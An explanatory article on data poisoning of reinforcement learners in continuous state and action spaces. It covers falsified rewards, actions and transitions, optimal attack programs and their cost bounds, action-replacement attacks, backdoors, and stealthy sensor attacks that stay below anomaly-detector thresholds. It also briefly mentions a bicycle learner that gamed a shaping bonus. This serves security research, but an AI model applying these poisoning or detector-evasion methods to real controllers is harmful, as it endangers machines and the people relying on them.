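# Data poisoning of reinforcement learning in continuous state and action spaces

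## How a reinforcement learner can be poisoned through its data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles and industrial processes, among other things. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the data the program trains on, without altering the learning algorithm, so that the program learns something the attacker wants.

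Researchers first studied poisoning on classifiers and other supervised learners. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) extended it to reinforcement learning in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. They edited the rewards in a stored training set so that the learner adopted a behaviour they had chosen. One of their test cases was a simulated vehicle that learns to drive to a point and stop there. This case is simple enough to work through by hand if the vehicle moves only along a straight line.

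### A vehicle that learns to stop

The *state* describes the situation at a given moment. For the vehicle, it is a position p, measured from the stopping point, and a velocity v. The *action* is what the controller does in that state, here applying a constant force for a tenth of a second. The *transition* is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, usually with some randomness. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to pick an action in each state.

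After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a single number. Control engineers usually use costs instead, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for both fields, treats a reward as a negative cost. In Ma and colleagues' vehicle example, the cost is half the squared position, plus half the squared velocity, plus a tenth of the squared force. The reward therefore reaches its maximum, zero, when the vehicle stands still at the stopping point and applies no force.

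A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. In an example from the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, the learner's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The vehicle's γ is 0.9 and its steps last a tenth of a second, so its horizon is roughly one second.

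The *Q-function* gives the expected total reward, after discounting, of taking a given action in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onwards under the policy, and E averages over the possible next states. A learner can improve its current policy by computing the policy's Q-values and then switching, in each state, to the action with the highest Q-value. Repeating these two steps eventually leads to an optimal policy. An attacker who can reorder the Q-values in a state can therefore change which action the learner takes there.

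### One training record

Experience reaches the learner as records with four entries: state, action, reward, next state. Suppose the vehicle is at position 1, moving away from the stopping point at velocity 1, and the controller applies a force of −1. With the mass (1) and friction coefficient (0.5) that Ma and colleagues use, and leaving out their small random disturbance, the record reads:

((1, 1), −1, −1.1, (1.1, 0.85))

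The vehicle has moved slightly further out and slowed slightly, at a cost of 1.1. An attacker could falsify any of the four entries, and falsifying each one affects the learner differently.

- **Reward.** Replace −1.1 with 0, and weak braking while running away from the target appears to cost nothing. The estimated Q-value of that action goes up.
- **Next state.** Replace (1.1, 0.85) with (0, 0), and a weak push appears to bring the vehicle to rest at the target within a tenth of a second. A learner that plans with dynamics fitted to enough such records will brake too gently and overshoot.
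- **Action.** Replace −1 with +1, and a forward push appears to slow the vehicle down. With enough of these records the learner gets the sign of its own controls wrong.
- **State.** Replace position 1 with position −1, and the learner attaches the outcome to a place where it never happened.

How much damage each kind of corruption does depends on the learning algorithm. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) took stored datasets from simulated walking robots and added random noise of one standard deviation to a single entry in 30% of the records. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. On a one-legged robot called Hopper, implicit Q-learning scored 76 with corrupted actions, 70 with corrupted rewards, 52 with corrupted states and 1 with corrupted next states.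 The algorithm fits its Q-values to the target r + γV(s′). They explain that noise in the reward barely changes the spread of these targets, while a false next state can give V(s′) almost any value, producing a few extreme targets that dominate the fit.

Other algorithms had different weaknesses. EDAC, which trains a group of Q-functions and relies on their pessimistic estimates, scored 101 with corrupted actions but only 3 with corrupted rewards. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and doesn't use the rewards or next states, so corrupting either one didn't affect it, but it scored only 19.5 in both cases.

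Random noise is a weak stand-in for an attacker, who chooses each change for its effect. Testing with random noise can also understate the danger of corrupted rewards. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) uses a harsher reward corruption because small ones often have little effect on offline learners. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered only the recorded next state in a limited fraction of the records. They chose the alterations by optimisation, and performance fell substantially across a range of continuous-control tasks.

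### Stored batches and live learning

A *batch* or *offline* learner trains on a fixed set of records collected earlier. The attacker can read the whole set and change any part of it before training starts. An *online* learner repeatedly acts, receives feedback and updates its policy. Zhang and Zhu (2019) point out in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* that this makes the attacker's planning much harder, since the attacker must decide what to do with the current record without knowing any future ones. Reinforcement learning complicates planning further because a false reward changes which action the learner tries next, and therefore which data it receives.

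Zhang and Zhu also argued that live data streams are the more realistic target, because outsiders can rarely alter training data on a company's internal server. That argument is weaker now. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that developers train on openly shared datasets that anyone may contribute to. Hu and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, in which a developer trains a model once on a large general dataset and then periodically retrains it on logs from robots in the field, so an attacker needs access only to the logs.

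Online learners have their own measure of performance, *regret*: the total reward a learner loses, over training, compared with the best policy. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, write it, for tasks that run on indefinitely without discounting, as

regret after T steps = ρ\* · T − (r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎)

where ρ\* is the best policy's average reward per step. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

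An attacker can exploit this desirable property. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, consider an attacker who observes each state, action and true reward and passes a false reward to the learner. If the attacker can make a target policy look best by a clear margin without changing the rewards along that policy, a no-regret learner will stray from it in only a vanishing share of episodes, and the attacker has to falsify rewards only when it strays. The learner does well by the false rewards, but its regret in the true task may grow without limit. Such false rewards do not exist for every task, and the same researchers proved that some tasks resist attacks that need so little falsification, even when the learner has no special defence.

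Both batch and online learners can be model-free or model-based. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines a *model-free* learner as one that derives its policy or values directly from experience, and a *model-based* learner as one that first estimates how the environment behaves and then works out a policy from that estimate. The vehicle's learner is model-based and fits transitions and rewards separately, so false next states corrupt its model of the physics but false rewards do not. A model-free learner such as implicit Q-learning uses both the reward and the next state to compute a single target value.

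### From ten cells to a line

A simplified version of the problem places the vehicle on a strip of ten cells, ignores its velocity, and allows three actions: move one cell left, move one cell right, or stay. This gives 30 state-action pairs, and the learner can keep a separate value for each in a table. Problems with finitely many states and actions are called *tabular*. The tabular learner that Ma and colleagues attack estimates the reward of each pair by averaging the recorded rewards for that pair. A false reward therefore changes only one reward estimate, though it can still affect the Q-values of other cells through discounted future rewards. To install a target policy, the attacker must make the target action's Q-value exceed those of the two alternatives in each of the ten cells, which gives 20 inequalities.

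On a real line, the position and the force can each be any number, so no table can hold them all. Two records will almost never share exactly the same state, which leaves nothing to average. The learner has to fit a function instead, such as a neural network or a formula with a handful of coefficients. Each record then affects the whole function, and a false reward recorded at position 1 may change the estimated value at position 3. An attacker's changes therefore reach further, but the attacker can no longer set the value of each state independently. The target action also has competitors very close to it. If the target force is −1, a force of −1.0001 is a different action with nearly the same effect.

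A finer grid would help, but it makes the table grow quickly. Ma and colleagues' vehicle moves in a plane, so its state has four numbers and its action has two. Dividing the range of each number into ten cells gives a million state-action pairs.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic cost

One family of continuous problems has an exact solution that needs no grid. Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action. *Linear dynamics* means that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus a random disturbance w:

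x₍t+1₎ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

*Quadratic cost* means that the penalty grows with the square of the state and of the action:

cost = ½ xᵀQx + qᵀx + uᵀRu + c

The matrix Q in this formula is a set of weights on the state. It shares its letter with the Q-function by an unlucky convention and has nothing else to do with it. R weighs the action, and the vector q moves the point at which the cost is lowest. The optimal controller for such a system is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, and its policy is a straight-line formula:

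u = Kx + k

K is the *gain* and k the *offset*. The gain is found by solving a standard matrix equation that involves A, B and the cost weights. For the vehicle, with a target at the origin, the optimal policy along each axis is u = −1.32p − 2.39v, with no offset. It pushes the vehicle towards the target in proportion to its distance and brakes in proportion to its speed. In the state of the sample record, position 1 and velocity 1, the force is −3.71.

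Ma and colleagues gave their learner 400 records of the vehicle moving under random forces. From the clean records, it learned a nearly optimal policy, with main gains of −1.35 and −2.42 along the second axis and an offset close to zero. They then changed only the rewards. The learner produced practically the same gains, but the offset along the second axis was now 1.35. At position 1, the pull of −1.35 and the offset of +1.35 cancel, so the vehicle drives there as smoothly as before and stops one unit away from where it should. Together, the changes had a Euclidean size (the square root of the summed squares) of 0.73, about 0.6% of the original rewards' 112.94.

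### Attacks on a finished policy

A different kind of attack changes what a trained policy observes and leaves its training data alone. Ma and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to play the video game Pong, where an attacker alters pixels in the picture it receives. The policy stays the same, but it picks a wrong action because its input misrepresents the real state. Surveys of the field make the same distinction. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for instance, lists the poisoning of rewards, actions and transitions separately from attacks on observations at decision time.

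Poisoned training data and a tampered sensor can produce the same behavior. If an attacker makes the cleanly trained vehicle's position sensor read 1 too low along the second axis, the controller computes −1.35(p − 1) − 2.42v, which equals −1.35p − 2.42v + 1.35. Apart from the tiny gains that link the two axes, this is the poisoned policy, so the vehicle stops at the same wrong place. Once the sensor is repaired, the clean vehicle drives to the right point again, but the poisoned vehicle keeps stopping in the wrong place even with accurate sensors, as will every other vehicle that runs a copy of its policy. Checking sensor readings in operation doesn't help, because the fault entered through the training records.

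### Reward shaping

Designers also change rewards on purpose, to speed up learning. In *reward shaping*, they add an extra term to the true reward during training, such as a bonus for progress towards a goal, but still judge the result by the true reward alone. A badly chosen bonus can, in effect, poison the learner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case from 1998 in which a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

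*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions to the reward are sure to leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Any other addition may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that the added terms cancel along any path, leaving only the potential of the starting state. This lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking.

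Ma and colleagues compared reward shaping with poisoning on a two-state task small enough to check by hand. Staying in a state earns a reward of 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The training set holds one record for each of the four state-action pairs, and the attacker wants the learner to keep moving between states.

| Training rewards | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving |
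|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Shaped, with Φ = 10 in both states | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Both interventions change each of the four rewards by exactly 1, so both have a Euclidean size of 2. Shaping lowers both Q-values by 10 and staying remains the better action by 1, but poisoning makes the other action better. An auditor who checked only the size of the deviations in a reward log could not tell the two interventions apart.

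The classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed throughout training, but many current methods update the potential as the learner improves. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that one such method still converges in the tabular case. It sets the potential to the learner's current value estimate times a constant. If that constant lies within certain limits, the final Q-values again differ from the true ones only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state.

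## Why most of the research uses discrete states, and what it proves

Most proofs about poisoning also concern the tabular case. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, observed that most security studies of reinforcement learning assumed discrete states and actions, and that very few considered learning-enabled control, meaning feedback control of a physical system whose model, cost or policy comes from data. They cited studies but did not count them. They also had a reason to emphasize the gap, since they used it to justify their own paper, which poisons a continuous controller.

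### The claim against the literature

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) cites five studies that poison tabular learners and only one, by Sun and colleagues (2020), that poisons the rewards of a deep reinforcement learner. A deep reinforcement learner keeps its policy or Q-function in a neural network. The count is rough, because the five include Ma and colleagues' paper, half of which is about the continuous vehicle, but it still supports Huang and Zhu's impression.

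Surveys are of limited help because they don't sort attacks by whether the state space is discrete or continuous. In their survey of security and privacy, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) group attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the environment or the reward. They introduce reinforcement learning with a table of Q-values and a robot on a grid. The overview in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites eight papers in its discussion of deep reinforcement learning, all as examples of attacks on a trained policy's observations. Xu and colleagues' attack poisons the training of deep learners, but the overview lists it a few lines earlier, under reward poisoning, so a reader could miss that such attacks exist.

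The claim is out of date for experiments. Xu and colleagues poisoned several standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on classical control problems and on MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose benchmark robots take continuous actions. Yang, Zhong and colleagues' corrupted robot datasets and Hu and colleagues' falsified next states, both described above, are part of the same line of work. Some papers still treat continuous actions as an add-on. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) presents a backdoor attack, in which a hidden trigger makes the trained policy misbehave, for discrete actions. An appendix extends the attack to continuous actions "with minor adjustments" and tests the extension on a single two-player pushing game.

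The theory has moved more slowly. The other half of Ma and colleagues' 2019 paper gave a theory of poisoning for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which Huang and Zhu extended. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) brought guarantees to continuous spaces for an attacker who tampers with actions. In 2026 Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues published an exact test of whether an attacker can install a given policy with little tampering. The test covers linear MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of state and action. Tabular problems are a special case. But the paper discusses continuous spaces in only one short paragraph, and its efficient method for computing the answer assumes finitely many states and actions. Huang and Zhu's remark therefore still fits the proofs fairly well, though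 no survey has counted them.

### Poisoning a table as a convex program

The tabular half of Ma and colleagues' paper shows why theorists like tables. As in the vehicle example, the attacker changes only the recorded rewards. The attacker may set them to any number and knows how the learner estimates rewards and transitions. Given a target policy π†, the attacker looks for the smallest change in the rewards that makes the learner adopt it:

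minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ₐ, subject to

1. R̂(s, a) = the average of the false rewards recorded for (s, a)
2. Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′))
3. Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

Here r⁰ is the true rewards, r is the false ones, and P̂ is the transition probabilities that the learner estimates from the data. The subscript on the norm sets how the attacker measures the size of the change to the rewards. A subscript of 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes, 2 gives their Euclidean size, and ∞ gives the largest single change. The margin by which the target action must beat every other action is ε. If the attacker required only a strict inequality, it could always make the change slightly smaller, so no smallest change would exist.

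All three constraints are linear in the unknowns. The second would normally contain the value of the best action in the next state, which is a maximum and so not linear. But the third constraint makes the target action the best one in every state, so its value can replace the maximum. The probabilities P̂ are constants because the attacker does not change the recorded transitions. Minimising a norm under linear constraints is a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also global, so a standard solver finds the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies the constraints. For the strip of ten cells and three actions, with one record per pair, the program has 30 false rewards, 30 reward estimates, 30 Q-values and the 20 inequalities counted earlier.

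Ma and colleagues also proved that the program has a solution for every target policy. Their proof uses the one-to-one correspondence between rewards and optimal Q-values that holds when the transitions are fixed and the discount factor is below 1.

To get from rewards to Q-values, start with any table of Q-values and repeatedly replace each entry with its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each round shrinks the largest difference between any two starting tables by at least the factor γ, so all of them converge to the same table. To get back from Q-values to rewards, solve the same equation for the reward:

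R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

So an attacker can choose any Q-table that favours the target policy and calculate the rewards that produce it. The proof uses a simple table, with ε for the target action in each state and 0 for every other action. The best value in every state is then ε, so the target actions need a reward of (1 − γ)ε and the others −γε.

### The two-state task and the cost bounds

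In the two-state task from the discussion of reward shaping, the attacker got the learner to keep moving by swapping the rewards for staying (1) and moving (0). The poisoned rewards are a Euclidean distance of 2 from the originals, and the solver returns this same swap when the required margin is 1. The proof's construction, which gives a reward of 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying, also works, but it changes two rewards by 1.9 and two by 0.1, a Euclidean distance of about 2.69.

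Ma and colleagues bounded the cost of the cheapest attack from both sides. Let D be the *shortfall*: the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's clean Q-value falls below that of its best competitor plus the margin. Let T be the number of records and n the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. Measured by Euclidean size, the cost then satisfies

½ (1 − γ) · D · √n ≤ cost ≤ ½ (1 + γ) · D · √T

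In the two-state task, the clean Q-values are 10 for staying and 9 for moving. With a margin of 1, the shortfall is 2. The data has four records, one for each state-action pair, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The true cost of 2 is well within them.

The upper bound comes from raising every target action's Q-value by D/2 and lowering every other Q-value by D/2. When the attacker converts the new Q-values back into rewards, no reward changes by more than ½(1 + γ)D, which is 1.9 here, and four changes of 1.9 have a Euclidean norm of 3.8. In this task, the shift changes the Q-values in each state from 10 and 9 to 9 and 10. The best value in each state is still 10, so the discounted term doesn't change, and each reward changes by only 1.

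The lower bound is looser. Changing every reward by at most c can move a Q-value by at most c/(1 − γ), which is ten times c in this task. Changes of 0.1 would close the shortfall if they could raise one action's Q-value by the full amount and lower the other's by the same amount. They can't do this because both actions lead to equally valuable states. Extra reward later on raises both Q-values equally, so the immediate rewards have to close the whole gap.

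Before computing an attack, an attacker or auditor can use even loose bounds to estimate how much the data must change to produce a target policy, because the shortfall depends only on the clean data. For a given shortfall, the bound on the sum of absolute changes grows with the number of records, the Euclidean bound grows with the square root of that number, and the bound on the largest single change stays the same.

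Ma and colleagues then ran the attack on two grid worlds, mazes of cells in which the learner moves left, right, up or down. They took these discrete benchmarks from a neighbouring field, research on teaching. In one maze each step gave a reward of −1, or −10 on certain cells, and the attacker wanted the learner to take a different route to the same goal. This required changing the rewards by a Euclidean distance of 2.64, about 12% of the size of the original rewards. In the other maze the learner originally went to a nearby goal worth 1 instead of a distant one worth 2, and steering it to the distant goal required a change of only 0.38, or about 3%. The false rewards made the desired route more attractive and the original route less so. In the first maze the largest changes were mostly near the start, where a reward counts for more in the Q-values that decide the route.

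An attacker who instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes gets a sparse attack, which falsifies only a small fraction of the records. This is easier to carry out and harder to detect.

### What a continuous space takes away

The program needs at least one record for every state-action pair, because otherwise the learner has no average to compute. The continuous vehicle controller learned from 400 records, but a tabular learner on the grid of a million state-action pairs described earlier would need at least a million. With exactly one record per pair, the upper Euclidean bound would be 19,000 times the lower one (950 and 0.05 times the shortfall), compared with 38 times in the two-state task. Using twenty cells per dimension instead of ten would raise the number of pairs to 64 million and make the upper bound eight times as high for the same shortfall. Xu and colleagues write that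 the difficulty of the tabular attack problem grows with the number of states and actions, which "become infinite" in continuous spaces.

The correspondence between rewards and Q-values does hold on a continuous space when rewards are bounded, because the shrinking argument doesn't depend on the number of states. But the learner's fitted function can't reproduce every Q-function the attacker might choose. For example, the vehicle's learner always ends up with a straight-line policy, so false rewards can't teach it to coast until it is one unit from the target and then brake hard.

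Constraint 3 contains one inequality for every competing action in every state, so it has infinitely many inequalities when states and actions are continuous. If the Q-function varies smoothly with the action, the target action cannot beat every competitor by a fixed margin, because nearby actions have almost the same value.

Xu and colleagues also describe two practical obstacles. Some tabular attacks need at least as much computing power as the learner, which is infeasible when the learner already takes a lot of computing power to train. Researchers also understand tabular algorithms well enough to see where they are weak, but have much less theory about deep ones. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for an attack that does a lot of damage with limited changes, rather than the optimal attack.

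### A learner under attack while it trains

Ma and colleagues' attacker edits a finished dataset, whereas the attacker in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) falsifies rewards one at a time as the learner acts. The learner uses Q-learning, which after each step moves one entry in a Q-table towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It usually takes the action with the highest current value and sometimes a random one. The attacker knows the environment and sees the current Q-table, but cannot change any reward by more than Δ.

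Zhang and colleagues proved that the learner's Q-values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones, however the attacker varies the changes over time. If Δ is small compared with the gaps between the actions' Q-values, the attacker cannot reverse the actions' order. This gives two thresholds below which attacks fail. A third threshold, above which attacks succeed, comes from the same up-and-down shift of the Q-table that explains Ma and colleagues' upper bound. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for a five-state chain, next to the values their formulas give for the two-state task.

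| Limit on each reward change | Guaranteed outcome | Two-state task | Five-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½(1 − γ) × the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state | The learner ends up with the correct policy | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
| Below ½(1 − γ) × the largest gap between the best action and the target action in any state | The attacker cannot keep the target policy in place | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
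| Above ½(1 + γ) × the largest amount by which the target action trails a competitor | The attacker can install the target policy | 0.95 | 0.132 |

The theorems don't settle whether an attack can succeed when the limit falls between the thresholds, and that range is wide. In the two-state task, an attacker with a limit slightly above 0.5 can set the reward a little over 0.5 for moving and a little under 0.5 for staying, so the learner comes to prefer moving. On the chain, Zhang and colleagues found attacks that worked with a limit of 0.1, below the upper threshold of 0.132. A designer can rely on the lower thresholds as a guarantee of safety, but attacks can succeed before the limit reaches the upper one.

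They also proposed a defence based on the result, which is to design the rewards so that the best action beats the others by a wide gap. In a continuous action space, this defence has the same problem as the attacker's margin. The second-best action differs only slightly from the best one, so the smallest gap is zero and the first row guarantees nothing. The second row refers only to the target action, which may be far from the best one, so its formula still gives a positive number, although the proof is for a learner with a table.

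The other main result is that adaptive attacks can be faster than non-adaptive ones. A non-adaptive attacker always falsifies the reward for a given state and action in the same way, and waits for the learner's random exploration to reach every part of the task. An adaptive attacker watches the Q-table and uses false rewards to steer the learner. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack leads the learner to the most distant target state first, fixes the learner's behaviour there, and then moves on to the next without undoing its earlier changes.

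On the five-state chain, where the attacker wanted the learner to keep bumping into the wall at the far end, a non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack, with a limit of 1, needed about 30 steps, or 13 when Zhang and colleagues refined it with a deep reinforcement learner. This comparison overstates the adaptive attack's advantage because its limit was looser, and with a limit of 0.1 adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. But on chains of three to twelve states, with a generous limit of 2 for every method, the delay still grew roughly exponentially with the number of states for the best non-adaptive attack they found, and only linearly for the adaptive ones.

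The theorem gives an exponential upper bound on the delay for non-adaptive attacks, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that they "require exponential steps". A cleverer non-adaptive attack might be faster. The bound for the adaptive attack is polynomial in the number of states only if the attacker targets very few of them, on the order of the logarithm of the total, and if the limit on each change is large enough never to constrain the attack. An attacker who wants to replace a whole continuous control policy has infinitely many target states, so the bound gives no information about that case.

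### Tasks where false rewards are not enough

According to Ma and colleagues, an attacker can install any policy, but Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this is impossible for some tasks and target policies. The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. Rangi and colleagues require every reward, genuine or poisoned, to lie between 0 and 1, as it would if the learner rejected values outside the known range. To limit the amount of tampering, they also let the attacker interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy.

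Their counterexample has two states and episodes of two steps. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving earns 1 from either. The attacker wants the learner always to stay. A learner that starts in the first state and always stays earns 0.5 in total. If it moves and then stays, the attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0 but no lower, and cannot change the 0.6 that follows, because staying is the action the attacker wants. Moving and then staying therefore earns at least 0.6, which is more than always staying earns. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover the same example as a special case of their test, with −0.1 as the best margin the attacker can reach.

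The attack works if either restriction is lifted. If false rewards may be negative, a reward of −0.2 for moving lowers the total for disobeying to 0.4. If the attacker may falsify rewards for staying, cutting the 0.6 to 0.2 does the same, but the total interference keeps growing if episodes also start in the second state. A hard range check on a real controller's rewards can therefore put some target policies out of reach of an attacker who must keep interference low. It isn't a general defence, because the theorem shows only that some tasks have such policies.

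Rangi and colleagues also considered an attacker who intercepts the learner's chosen action and executes a different one. The learner then records the action it chose, with the real reward and next state that followed from the executed action. In the two-state example, this attacker also fails, but narrowly. When the learner tries to move, the attacker can make it stay, but disobeying the target policy then earns the same 0.5 as obeying it, so the learner has no reason to prefer that policy.

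An attacker who can change both rewards and actions can always succeed. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. This requires no knowledge of the environment. Against a learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the amount of tampering (the total change in rewards plus the number of replaced actions) also grows with the square root, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many episodes requires roughly ten times as much tampering. Rangi and colleagues showed that no attack can achieve slower growth against every such learner.

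If rewards have no fixed range, the attacker can succeed by falsifying rewards alone, and the total manipulation required grows at the same rate. The attacker estimates the average reward of each state-action pair from the learner's experience, and penalizes each departure from the target policy heavily enough to outweigh any possible future gain. This method also depends on a table, because the attacker keeps a separate count and estimate for every pair. In a continuous space, the learner would almost never visit the same pair twice, so almost no count would rise above one.

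### Replacing actions only

In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) study an attacker who can only replace actions; their example is someone who tampers with the brake signal of a self-driving car. They measure the attacker's effort by the number of steps at which the attacker replaces the action.

An obvious strategy is for the attacker to swap two actions, executing the target action when the learner picks the best action, and the best action when the learner picks the target. The learner then sees the target action produce the best results and settles on it. But the attacker must then intervene at almost every step, and the car performs as well as before because it still executes the best action.

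Their better strategy leaves the target action alone and replaces every other choice with the worst action available, so that any departure from the target policy appears to turn out badly. It works only if the target action is never itself the worst one, since otherwise the attacker has nothing worse to substitute. Rangi and colleagues' counterexample breaks exactly this condition: in the last step, staying is the worse of the two actions. When the condition holds and the attacker knows the environment, Liu and Lai prove that

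expected number of replaced actions ≤ R(T) / Δₘᵢₙ

where R(T) is a bound on the learner's regret over T steps and Δₘᵢₙ is the smallest difference, over all states and steps of an episode, between the value of the target action and that of the worst action. A better learner has lower regret, so it is cheaper to attack.

Both parts of this fraction depend on the table being finite. A tabular learner has to try every state-action pair, so its regret bound grows with the number of pairs, and the attacker's bound grows with it. The denominator contains the smallest of finitely many positive differences, which is always positive. Over a continuum of states, the differences can shrink towards zero, for instance near states where the choice of action hardly matters. The bound then becomes infinite, even though the target action is not the worst one in any state.

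A finite list of actions partly protects the learner because, as Liu and Lai point out, it severely limits the attacker, who can only substitute another action from the list. Someone who tampers with a continuous brake signal can choose any force in the range, but has to find a bad one without trying them all. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks, describes LcBT, a black-box attack on continuous actions by Luo and colleagues. LcBT does this search by combining Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of options by sampling, with cautious estimates of how good each option is.

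## Listing what an attacker can change in a learned control loop

The attacks described so far assume the attacker can already change a reward, an action or a stored record. On a real machine, the attacker must first gain access to it. In a learned control loop, sensors measure the state and send it to the controller, which sends commands to actuators such as motors, valves or brakes. A logger stores what happened, and each step gets a cost. Developers often train the first version of the policy in a simulator, and some later retrain it on logs from operation. An attacker can therefore interfere in six places: the cost signal, the sensor readings, the actuator commands, the stored dataset, the simulator, and the buffer of recent records used for *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model).

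### Attacks on a running loop

Control engineers have long studied tampering with sensors and actuators in a loop that is already running. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) compares such attacks by what the attacker knows about the system in advance, which signals they can read, and which they can alter or block. In the paper's setup, an anomaly detector uses a model of the machine to predict each measurement. It raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between the received and predicted measurements, reaches a threshold. An attack is stealthy if the residual stays below that threshold.

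In *false data injection*, the attacker adds an error to a sensor reading or an actuator command. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) adds the condition that the false data should not affect the residual. Teixeira and colleagues analysed a constant error that the attacker phases in slowly, so that no single step stands out. If the attacker adds a tenth of the remaining error at every step, the error reaches 65% of its final size after ten steps. The threshold still limits the final error, because a constant error generally leaves a constant residual. The attacker needs some knowledge of the model but doesn't have to read any signals.

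In a *replay attack*, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back later while interfering with the machine in some other way. The playback requires no model. It can hide the interference if the attacker controls every sensor channel, but genuine readings from any other channels may reveal the attack. According to *Cybersecurity Challenges in Distributed Control* (2021), attackers usually do this when the system is in a steady state. Old readings look most like current ones during that time.

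*Denial of service* blocks the signals, which requires neither knowledge of the system nor eavesdropping. Missing data is obvious, though operators may blame a poor network. When a signal is blocked, controllers commonly keep using the last value they received. If neither the machine nor the controller diverges without feedback, a stable loop stays stable under random blocking at any rate below 100%.

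Falsified data poses a different problem for a learner than blocked data because nothing marks which samples are false. When data is blocked, as Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, a designer can see which samples are missing and treat them as gaps.

### What remains after the intruder leaves

Damage from poisoned training data outlasts the attack. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who alters sensor readings while the designer collects data and stops before the controller goes into service. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changes only the recorded states and never touches the machine, its sensors or its actuators during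 operation.

A machine with a single state illustrates Digge and colleagues' attack. Suppose the true dynamics are x′ = x + u, and the attacker adds twice the current state to every recorded next state. From state 1 with no force, the machine stays at 1, but the false record gives 3. The data now fit x′ = 3x + u perfectly. A designer might choose u = −3x, which should bring the state to zero in one step. On the real machine, it gives x′ = −2x, so the state changes sign and doubles at every step. Any other controller u = Kx that stabilises the false system also fails on the real machine, because 3 + K must lie between −1 and 1, which puts 1 + K between −3 and −1.

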